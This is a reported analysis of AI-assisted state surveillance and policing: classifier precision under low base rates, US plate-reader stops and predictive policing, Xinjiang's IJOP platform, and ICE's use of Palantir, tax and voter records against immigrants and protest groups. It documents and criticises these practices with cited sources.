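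The same arithmetic is much less reassuring about political surveillance. If a government were looking for supporters of an opposition movement, and they made up a million of the 10 million people, the software from the example would flag 990,000 supporters and 9,000 others, so 99 percent of the people flagged would be supporters. Even with a poor classifier that detects 80 percent of supporters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, the figure would be 64 percent.

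### Drivers stopped because of their routes

In the United States, movement alerts have already led to roadside searches. Plate readers normally look for vehicles on a list, which helps police find stolen cars (Greenwood, 2026, *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*). Matches are rare, making up about 0.25 percent of the more than 360 million images that San Jose's cameras took in 2024, according to a lawsuit described in Reason's *San Jose's 'Creepy' and 'Deeply Intrusive' ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026). In an ACLU report, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*, Stanley (2026) argues that police have moved from investigating suspicious vehicles to generating suspicion about drivers who weren't on any list.

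In September 2025, an officer stopped Grace Knowles, a young woman from Virginia who was driving from New Orleans towards Florida, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He later told her that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". His system had no sightings of her car in New Orleans, and he took that as a sign that she was lying about having been there. He relaxed when she produced a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. This is her own account, and Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* notes that the ACLU hasn't identified the software he used.

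Alek Schott's case is much better documented, through court records. In March 2022 Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, drove from the Houston area to a town near the Mexican border and back the next day. Border Patrol agents passed a tip to a Texas deputy through a WhatsApp group. The deputy stopped Schott for crossing a lane line, though dashcam footage showed he hadn't. Deputies searched his truck and found nothing illegal. In September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable and awarded him $76, one dollar for each minute of the stop, according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. His lawyers say the county used the practice against thousands of drivers over four years.

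A search can harm a driver even when it finds nothing illegal. At the Border Patrol's request, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who delivered parcels to families in Mexico. They found no contraband but arrested him for carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. The employer told Tau and Burke that clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer had cost about $20,000 in legal fees.

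Stanley's cases show that such stops happen, but most involve innocent drivers who complained, so they can't be used to estimate how often the alerts are right. Officials' accounts differ widely. The deputy who searched Schott's truck said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former Border Patrol agent claimed that 85 percent of his stops turned up contraband once he learned which patterns to look for, while a former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. All three could be telling the truth, since smugglers must be more common on some roads than others and a skilled agent may ignore most alerts. The agency says that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers, but it won't describe the operations in detail.

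### How well predictive policing has worked

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Researchers have been able to test some of these forecasts because police record crimes whether or not the software predicted them.

In 2013, Chicago's police used a model to draw up a list of 426 residents it rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, so that officers could intervene early. In a 2016 evaluation, Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who weren't on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, however, and the researchers suspected that police had used the list to look for culprits.

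Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were among the 426 people on the list. That is still nearly 50 times the city's average homicide rate, so the model had found a group in real danger. But it missed more than 99 percent of the victims, and more than 99 percent of the people on the list were not killed that year. The police said later versions of the model were better.

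Forecasts of where crimes will happen have had mixed results. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5 percent. Patrols can't have deterred many of the other predicted crimes, because the police said they had hardly used the predictions.

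George Mohler and colleagues got a much better result from an earlier version of the method in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2015. On some days officers received maps from the software, and on others from human crime analysts. Patrols that followed the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. In both Los Angeles and Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. A forecast that is usually wrong can still be worth following if it only changes a patrol car's route.

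### When wrongful detentions cost the state little

How precise a list needs to be depends on what officials do with it and how much a mistake harms them. Let *B* be the value they place on detaining a real plotter and *C* the harm to them from detaining an innocent person. Detention seems worthwhile to them if the list's precision is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is ten times *C*, more than 9 percent of the people on the list must be real plotters. If *B* is a thousand times *C*, 0.1 percent is enough. The first screening in the example, at 1 percent, is well above that threshold.

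Independent courts, a free press and elections all raise *C*, and may lead police to check a flagged person's alibi before making an arrest. Without them, an innocent person suffers just as much from detention, but officials bear very little of that harm. Even in Texas, the jury awarded Schott only a tiny sum, though a court order against the county's practice would matter much more.

In the West Bank, the models' precision can matter little. Several of +972 Magazine's sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough to put a Palestinian in administrative detention, which lasts six months, is renewable and requires no charge or trial. One said that a division commander sometimes wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. A commander with a target like that needs names more than accurate predictions, and the Israeli sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the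 models' errors.

A government may also want people to know that it detains suspects on weak evidence, because this can frighten others into avoiding anything that looks suspicious. But detaining all 10,000 people from the first screening would strain the prisons of a country of 10 million, which would have about 14,000 prisoners at the world's average imprisonment rate. It would also anger the detainees' families, and if the arrests seemed random, people would have less reason to think that obedience would keep them safe.

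## The policing platform in Xinjiang

From 2017, China's government detained a much larger share of the population in Xinjiang than before. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region, which is in China's far northwest. Credible estimates put the number of people in its "political education" camps at up to a million. Officials found many of these people through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for investigation.

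The government was responding to real violence. In 2009, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The Associated Press (AP) investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that officials blamed the riots on a failure to identify dangerous people in time. Police databases were unconnected, so the government set out to combine them with data from banks, railways and phone companies.

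### What the app's code revealed

The main source on how the platform works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the app that police and other officials use to communicate with the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered it. The researchers could read the code and recreate many of the screens. Because they had no password and didn't connect to the platform's servers, they learned what officials were instructed to look for through the app, but not how the central system selected its targets or how many people each rule flagged.

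An app may also contain code that it doesn't use. Human Rights Watch first reported that the platform's app relied on face recognition from the Chinese company Face++, then issued a correction after confirming that the Face++ code didn't work.

| Record | How the authorities got it | What could trigger an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | Wi-Fi sensors, checkpoint scanners, searches by police | A phone registered to someone else; a phone that drops off the network; any of 51 network tools |
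| Identity cards | Checkpoints | Using another person's card; leaving the registered area without permission |
| Vehicles and fuel | Vehicle checkpoints, petrol stations | A driver buying fuel for a car registered to someone else |
| Electricity | Household consumption data | "Unusual" use |
| Home visits | Officials' questions and observations | Avoiding neighbours or the front door; collecting money for mosques |
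| Relationships | Family details entered by officials | A relative who has a new phone number or has gone abroad |

The 51 network tools included WhatsApp, Telegram and virtual private networks, which hide what people do online. Using them wasn't a crime. Most of the flags didn't mention religion or ethnicity, and many had no clear connection to terrorism.

The platform attaches these records to each person's national identity number, so police rarely need the statistical matching that other agencies use to join databases. Petrol stations, for example, read a car's plate and make the driver swipe an identity card. Software can then detect a borrowed car simply by comparing the driver's number with the owner's. The authorities also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and police can link this data to the same number.

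### From a flag to a detention

If a man buys petrol for his brother's car, the platform detects the mismatch and sends a nearby official an "investigative mission". The official must find out why the man was driving the car, choose a reason from a menu, and state whether the case looks suspicious enough for the police to pursue. For unusual electricity use, the menu includes new appliances, renovation, farming, and tools with "no reasonable domestic use".

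Some missions also require the official to search the person's phone and record their bank accounts, vehicles and relatives. Each visit adds data that can lead to more visits. One woman told Human Rights Watch that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had used her phone number. The mother said eleven years, and he accused her of lying because he had it recorded as seven. She was so frightened that she accidentally hung up, and then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained the mother and son for buying the card and using it to call the daughter.

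Police and other administrative officials decided on their own whom to detain. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, but neither appears to have been involved.

The platform also sends alerts to checkpoints, which identify people by their identity cards, faces or phones. Some checkpoints have scanners that record the identifying codes of passing phones without the owners' knowledge. The app's code contains three instructions for handling people who match an alert: collect information, hold them for questioning, or arrest them immediately.

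People outside the camps also faced limits on their movement. Depending on how much of a threat officials considered them, they might have to stay at home, remain in their registered area, keep out of public places or stay in China. Alim, a former detainee, could move freely for a week after his release. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to the station. They advised him to avoid public places and said that the list changed every day. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks. Such limits let the government control far more people than its prisons could hold, while most of them continued to work.

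### Simple rules and a great deal of labour

Much of the platform seems to consist of rules such as "if the driver isn't the owner, investigate". A confidential government bulletin, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), describes one output, a list of at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times. An ordinary database search can produce such a list. According to Kang, administrators also gave people scores, often out of 100, and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur.

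Some of the cameras used AI to recognise faces. Human Rights Watch couldn't tell whether the central system also learned from data. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents for ICIJ, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgment. The code and the bulletins are more consistent with crude rules that produced lists officials were afraid to question. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the regional government, told AP that officers heard that "computers cannot lie". Meanwhile, the software company Landasoft was rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly labelled high-risk could be released.

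The system needed an enormous workforce. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 police officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts. From 2014 it also sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, and some of them regularly stayed overnight with Muslim families. Together, there was about one new officer or visiting official for every 80 of the region's roughly 24 million residents, not far below the density of Stasi staff and informers in East Germany. The comparison is rough, because the visitors may not all have served at the same time. Still, the size of the workforce suggests that the software directed human watchers more than it replaced them.

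### How the app scored officials

The app also monitored its users. It recorded their location when they submitted information, and a "my score" screen rated their progress on assigned tasks. Human Rights Watch found another screen, "leader supervision", where superiors could check on users.

Failing to carry out orders was dangerous, particularly for officials from ethnic minorities. A civil servant told AP that he had helped arrest a young policeman who had sent many people to the camps before being flagged himself.

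This pressure led to too many arrests at first and worthless reports later. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) includes an account from an official who carried out the platform's tasks. The official said that each locality had a quota for arrests, so officials began to detain drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later, the official said, they grew tired and resentful and rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in his fields, and when he said yes, they filled in the form.

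### The China Cables and the Aksu list

In 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, leaked documents that included a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the platform. One of the bulletins, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures with about 10 million residents.

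| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials had dealt with 18,485 of these people, detaining 89 percent and clearing very few. The bulletin attributes the remaining cases to a failure to investigate hard enough. Some people had moved away, some identity cards belonged to the dead, and students and public officials were "difficult to handle".

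The Aksu list is a spreadsheet from late 2018 that names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture and gives reasons for individual detentions. All were apparently Uyghurs whom the platform had flagged. Radio Free Asia passed the list to Human Rights Watch. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives.

One woman was listed because of four calls from a foreign number, which the list recorded to the second. When the researchers called the number, her sister answered. Another woman was listed because she had visited Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan, both cities in Xinjiang, five years earlier. Other reasons included repeatedly switching off a phone, studying the Quran in the 1980s, and being young and "untrustworthy".

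Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10 percent of the detainees, and accused none of them of committing or planning violence. About four-fifths of this group were on the list because of a relative. The list includes only detainees, so it can't show how many people officials investigated and cleared.

### The Chinese government's account

China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the camps were vocational centres that taught Mandarin, job skills and law, and that trainees' personal freedom was guaranteed. It also said that thousands of terrorist incidents had struck Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since. In 2025 the regional government told AP that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime, respects privacy and doesn't target any ethnic group, and it called the United States "a true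 surveillance state".

The denial is hard to believe. Mulvenon found that the documents exactly matched the format of classified Chinese files, and the camp manual orders staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes. The claim about terrorism could be true, but outsiders can't check it because the government controls information about violence in the region. Detaining hundreds of thousands of people might well stop some attacks, but that wouldn't show that the platform could tell attackers from anyone else, which is what Chinese authorities mean when they say it works "with precision".

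### What is known of the system now

*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the US research group C4ADS, still lists the IJOP among the platforms that process surveillance data in Xinjiang. Kondi writes that the government wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards forced labour. By then, officials were already also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and welfare programmes, and to choose "politically reliable" Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China.

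Newer contracts show surveillance becoming part of ordinary institutions. In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi ordered a system costing about $113,000, with 15 face recognition devices for its canteen and buildings. It logs students' meals and movements, and sends staff a photo of anyone who breaks curfew. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes another C4ADS study, of more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Categories in those records include "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return", which is much like a flag in the 2017 app. Contracts can show what officials wanted to buy, but not how well it works or whether the IJOP's rules have changed.

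Similar systems exist elsewhere in China. The company that built the IJOP won a contract worth nearly $43 million for one in Yinchuan, the capital of a region with many Hui Muslims. In 2026 News.ru, summarising a New York Times investigation, described a police platform in Zhangjiakou with records on almost 12,000 people, including foreign journalists and students. It combined their religion and addresses with hospital visits, fuel payments and train journeys. But ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices, called the coordination of China's surveillance equipment "partial at best".

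### Language models in policing and censorship

Chinese police are adding language models to their cameras. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation from May 2026. New cameras from Hikvision and Huawei can alert police when a crowd forms, and officers can search footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. The older network was built to find particular people, and the political scientist Minxin Pei says it was poor at guessing the intentions of anyone who wasn't already on a watchlist. The public security minister ordered the upgrade in 2024 after a series of violent attacks by individuals, whom a watchlist would probably have missed.

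The upgrade is fairly cheap because police can keep many of their old cameras and replace only the computers that process the video. The Insider's *FT*, another summary of the investigation, puts the budgets in 12 tenders at about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district. If China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts each spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the estimated 300 billion yuan cost of the first generation. The tenders don't show how often the new alerts are right.

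Language models could also take over some of the IJOP's work. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking "high-risk" Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. The proposed system closely resembles what the IJOP already did with simpler rules, though the proposal doesn't show that anyone built it.

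Censors can use language models to find criticism that contains no banned words. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive Chinese posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the dataset.

These models are weaker in minority languages. Lopez, in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, examines a 2026 law that bans content harmful to "ethnic unity". The Chinese models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. He tested what commercial models refuse to write, so police models might do better at detecting such speech. Lopez found that the state is collecting data to improve its models' grasp of these languages, which suggests the gap may not last.

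### Who buys Chinese surveillance systems

Chinese companies sell surveillance technology to many governments, including those of Iran and Russia. In 2025 a leak of more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes tools for monitoring and censoring the internet, identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers. Another Chinese company, Meiya Pico, equips police in Tibet to break into devices and also trains foreign police forces, according to Tibet Watch's *A Long Shadow*.

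The broadest counts of surveillance technology exports are older. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries and from American companies in 32. About half of the advanced democracies in his index used AI surveillance of some kind. In 2023 the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms had made 201 deals to export face recognition and American firms had made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, particularly in years of unrest. Neither count shows how buyers used the technology, and a city may want cameras mainly to catch thieves.

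Buyers may also expose their own data to China. Kondi reports that Beijing plans to serve Central Asian countries from data centres in Xinjiang, and Chinese law can force state-owned companies to hand over the data they store.

Franco (2026) argues in *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan* that the Taliban are receiving the Xinjiang model. In 2025 the BBC reported that police in Kabul were watching the city through 90,000 cameras, and that those its reporters saw were branded Dahua, a Chinese company. But the IJOP also depended on reliable identity numbers, petrol stations that checked every driver, and hundreds of thousands of officials who went door to door. A foreign government can't buy these from Dahua. It would have to put these in place itself or find software that makes them unnecessary.

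## Surveillance for immigration enforcement in the United States

Many of the kinds of records that officials in Xinjiang collected door to door already existed in the United States, held separately by agencies, states and companies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, has been connecting them. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as is the border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). One branch of ICE carries out deportations, and another, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), investigates crimes such as smuggling.

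Immigration surveillance in the United States began long before the current administration. A 2022 Georgetown University report, cited by Sahan Journal, found that ICE had scanned the driving-licence photos of one in three American adults and could locate three in four through their utility records. The main changes in 2025 were more money and more political will. Dou, Galocha and Schaul report in *The Powerful Tools in ICE’s Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters* that a budget law made ICE the country's best-funded law enforcement agency. ICE spent some of the money on biometric scanners, phone-location databases, spyware and drones.

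The government's stated aim is to find and deport people who are in the country unlawfully, which the law allows. Officers have to find people before they can arrest them, so a current address is often the most useful information in a record.

### Palantir's case files and target maps

HSI agents keep their files in Investigative Case Management, a Palantir system with records on people, businesses and vehicles. In June 2026, ICE gave Palantir an order worth about $45.8 million to combine these files with tools for analysing them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The new platform must exchange data with CBP, the Justice Department and the FBI.

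It will also store "derived analytical data", such as links the software finds between people, cars and addresses. ICE hasn't publicly explained what happens to those links if someone corrects or deletes the record behind them. An older ICE system deleted the analysis along with the source record, unless an analyst had attached it to an active case. The public privacy assessment for the case files dates from 2021, before the new platform existed.

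ICE also uses language models in Palantir's software to sort the tips that people send in about immigrants, according to FedScoop, and it plans to move its vetting of visa applicants onto Palantir's Foundry platform.

The most disputed product is ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement. US agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI systems. DHS's entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a modest tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, where they are hard to read in bulk, and puts them in a standard form. DHS decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that would have brought stricter oversight.

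The user guide, which 404 Media obtained, describes a more powerful tool that shows officers a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's address. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) adds that officers have testified under oath about using ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where many people with some immigration connection seem to live.

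Both descriptions could be accurate, because the AI may only tidy up addresses while the app it is part of helps agents decide which streets to visit. DHS says the AI's output isn't supposed to be the "principal basis" for a decision with legal consequences. But if agents go to a neighbourhood because of the map and question whoever they meet there, the map also affects people who aren't listed on it.

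Nobody outside the government knows how accurate the address scores are or how many arrests they have led to. According to La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026), the guide names about a dozen data sources, including some on US citizens. Federal law requires a privacy assessment for new systems like this, but Loftus (2026) found in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS had never published one for ELITE. DHS's website links instead to a 2019 assessment that ICE wrote for a different database before it acquired the app. Officials also told Loftus that some new employees could use ELITE before they had passed their background checks, which is a greater concern because ICE has just hired over 12,000 people quickly.

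In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's own minimal transparency standards for AI.

### Face scans, phones and number plates

The Mobile Fortify app lets an officer point a phone at someone's face and search government records for a match. CBP had previously matched faces mainly at ports of entry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, but ICE and CBP have used the app inside the country since May 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, the app helps officers confirm identities quickly when they have little information. DHS classifies the app as high-impact.

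Tech Policy Press mentions a case in which the app misidentified someone. PBS describes a US citizen in Minnesota whose scan produced no match. Agents let him go only when he showed his passport, which he had started carrying because he feared such an encounter.

According to a DHS privacy document, CBP stores every new photo from the app for 15 years, including photos of citizens and photos that match no one.

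ICE also has access to Webloc's phone-location data and to fake mobile masts, which pick up bystanders' phones too. Epstein writes that the companies Palantir and Babel Street apply machine learning to social media posts, and that the State Department uses similar tools to choose visas to revoke. Epstein, who opposes the programmes, also alleges that this software treats criticism of the administration as suspicious, but no published rule or code confirms this.

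Plate checks can also go wrong. In January 2026 an HSI agent swore that Border Patrol officers in St. Cloud, Minnesota, had run a white van's plate and found that its owner was "armed and dangerous" and in the country illegally. FOX 9's *Federal judge urges misconduct probe into immigration agents* reports that prosecutors later admitted that the owner was in the country lawfully and that the officers had "no legal basis" for the stop. The judge dismissed the charges against the man the officers had arrested. It isn't clear whether a database or the agents' story was wrong.

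### Tax, health and benefit records

Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, which makes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a good source of addresses. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share them with ICE, and several of its senior officials left over the deal. That summer ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289 records, about 4 percent of the number requested, before a judge stopped the sharing.

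Congress made tax records confidential after the Watergate scandal, with an exception for criminal investigations. The government argues, in a brief summarised by Thomson Reuters, that the law protects a taxpayer's name and mailing address less than the rest of a tax return, and that the IRS must comply with a valid request. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the agreement itself was lawful, according to Bloomberg Tax.

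A valid request has to include the taxpayer's address, but when ICE made requests under the agreement, the IRS's system accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The trial judge remarked that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an answer. ICE also named the same contact person for all 1.28 million requests, according to MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026), so it is hard to believe that each one belonged to a real investigation. On September 8, 2026, the same appeals court upheld the order against the procedure. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) quotes the court's objection that the system reviewed millions of records "without any individual review".

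ICE can therefore still ask for one suspect's address in a criminal case, but it can't check its whole list against the tax files this way. States and advocacy groups have fought similar transfers of other records.

| Records | What the federal government sought | Main rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Addresses of 1.28 million people for ICE | Agreement lawful (February 2026); order against the bulk procedure upheld (September 2026); appeal against a second order, in Massachusetts, still pending |
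| Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes | Access for ICE to data on about 79 million people | Sharing barred for the states that sued (August 2025); basic details such as addresses then allowed, but not medical information (December 2025) |
| Food aid | Recipients' personal data from every state | Demand blocked for the states that sued (October 2025) |

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the two injunctions in the tax-data litigation. ELITE draws on records from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid, though the government hasn't said exactly which ones.

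All these rulings share a weakness, because a court can stop future transfers much more easily than it can undo past ones. The appeals court said that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

### Voter rolls

ICE's own files show that the agency's interests have spread beyond immigration. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* reports that by late May 2026, ICE's Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) had received about 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department and had another 48.4 million from other sources. HSI was matching these records with other data to look for people who had voted illegally and for what it called "high-value targets".

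These files also contain some of the few figures ICE gives on its results. In 2025 its voter-fraud work produced more than 2,000 leads, and agents presented 68 cases to prosecutors. By May 2026 the agency had opened 418 cases and had not referred 318 of them for prosecution. It gave no total for convictions. Investigators also looked into more than 120 nonprofit organisations and repeatedly reported finding nothing "derogatory".

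ICE had prepared some of the voter data for possible use in ELITE, its deportation map. Palantir says that nobody ever entered the data, but a DHS official told Biometric Update that they couldn't "say for sure". ICE has the records and the means to combine them with the map, but there is no evidence that it has done so.

### How an observer's name reached the border

*Function creep* is the use of a tool or data beyond the purpose it was created for. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told The New Republic that surveillance is "infrastructure" that officials can justify for one purpose and later use for another. ICE's tools began to affect people who watch and film its officers.

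In January 2026, a woman in St. Paul and her husband were following a line of ICE vehicles when agents surrounded their car and greeted her by name. The Marshall Project reports that the agents had probably looked up her license plate. Michigan Public's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) reports that more than 30 people have described similar encounters under oath in an ACLU lawsuit. The government denies that its agents violated the Constitution. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* describes another Minnesota observer, who lost her fast-track travel privileges three days after she met an ICE agent. DHS gave no reason, so the timing is the only evidence that the two events are connected.

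The government has admitted that a Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) agent kept records on people who observed immigration arrests in Maine. Carlyn Williams observed arrests there in January 2026, and the agent, whom the court papers call J.C., entered her name and vehicle in Palantir's case management system. He made records on eight observers in all. The government says he thought they might be a threat to officers and wanted colleagues to have the information if they met the observers again.

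A 2016 privacy assessment describes an interface that continually copies such records from the case system to TECS, a database that CBP uses to screen travellers. In March 2026 border officers stopped Williams and her spouse for extra screening on their way home from Canada. In a court filing that September, the government acknowledged that J.C.'s entry had led to the stop. It hasn't said which flag or setting in the system caused the stop.

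One agent's opinion of a woman who was watching him work was enough to start this process, and no judge or supervisor is known to have checked that opinion. Each step had an ordinary justification, since agents need to warn one another about dangerous people and border officers should know whom investigators are looking for. ICE's leadership has denied keeping a database of protesters. The denial may well be true, because an entry in the ordinary case files had the same effect.

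### The Minnesota operation

The largest documented use of these tools against a protest movement was in Minnesota. In the winter of 2025–26 the government sent thousands of immigration agents to the state, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in protest. Federal officers shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. HSI opened an investigation called Operation Puppet Master four days after Pretti's death in late January, and later opened a second, Project Whipple Shield. The targets were unions, a climate group and socialist organisations that investigators believed were helping "violent opportunists and agitators". *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on documents that defence lawyer Kevin Riach filed in court in August.

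The political basis was National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump signed in September 2025 after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It orders the whole government to act against what officials describe as a rise in left-wing political violence, and it lists anti-capitalism and extremism on migration among the views behind that violence. Although a memorandum can't create a crime or override the Constitution, it can direct what investigators examine, and former prosecutors have criticised this one for directing them towards lawful political activity.

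Common Dreams' *'Minnesota 15' Case Reveals Largest US Government Spying on Left Since COINTELPRO* summarises Wired's October 2026 investigation of the operation. Homeland Security Investigations put 119 agents on a single case, and at least 11 went undercover in meetings, marches and encrypted Signal chats. They joined the chats as members, so they didn't have to break the encryption. The government also flew unarmed Reaper drones. Wired notes that the CIA's secret investigation of the movement against the Vietnam War had only 42 officers at its peak. The FBI did most of the spying on Americans in those years, however, so the comparison understates the earlier surveillance.

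Agents wrote down the license plates of people attending a meeting at a church in Roseville. They used the plates to get names, searched social media for pictures, and compiled an "intel work-up" on the people they identified. FOX 9's *Undercover DHS agents surveilled activists, labor unions during Operation Metro Surge* adds that agents used AI to search for protesters' photos online.

Agents followed the subject beyond Minnesota. In April, one went undercover to a talk at a church in Ann Arbor, Michigan, more than 600 miles away, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump admin conducted major surveillance operation in Minnesota during protest crackdown*.

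### Following the money

Investigators obtained financial records with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. The Intercept (2026) reports that on March 9 ICE demanded that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York turn over records of the Sunrise Movement's wire transfers since January 2023. The climate group says nobody told it about the demand, so it had no chance to object. ICE also sought years of records on several unions. One request asked the recipient to keep it secret indefinitely.

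HSI also used section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, under which an agency gives the Treasury a name and certifies that the case concerns terrorism or money laundering. Financial institutions across the country then check whether they have an account or transaction in that name. The agency learns only which institutions found a match, and has to get the details by other means. Emails that Talking Points Memo examined show HSI agents discussing the results of such a search, but don't show whom they had searched for.

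Congress wrote this provision to find terrorists' money, and HSI described its inquiry as one into "domestic terrorist financing", which on paper fit that purpose. But officials had begun to apply the word "terrorist" to a case that included a healthcare workers' union, though the law's wording hadn't changed.

### Crimes, charges and lawful protest

The government had alleged crimes to investigate. Prosecutors say that protesters threw blocks of ice at law enforcement vehicles on January 23, boxed in federal agents and put debris on a road. In June a grand jury indicted 15 people on charges that include conspiracy, stalking and assaults on federal officers. All have pleaded not guilty. Daniel Rosen, the chief federal prosecutor in Minnesota, said his office would distinguish between lawful protest and criminal conduct. Prosecutors told the court that the requests for financial records were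 "within the authority" of the agency, according to Michigan Public's *Churches, libraries and breweries* (2026).

The investigation's reach is much harder to defend. Prosecutors showed the grand jury a slide of 18 organisations in the supposed conspiracy, including the country's largest federation of unions and a small bicycle repair shop. As of August, none of the groups under investigation had faced charges. According to CBS News' *Federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups and unions, documents show*, one undercover agent reported that the Sunrise Movement had made clear it focused on "peaceful" protests. Five weeks later, ICE demanded records of its wire transfers anyway. Financial investigators sometimes need old records to recognise a new pattern of payments, but ICE declined to explain why it needed these.

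AI seems to have played a fairly small part in the operation, which took more than a hundred agents. Most of what the documents describe is undercover work, subpoenas and licence plate lookups, methods that would have been familiar to the FBI in the 1960s. The operation is better evidence of what officials were willing to do than of what software now lets them do with few people.

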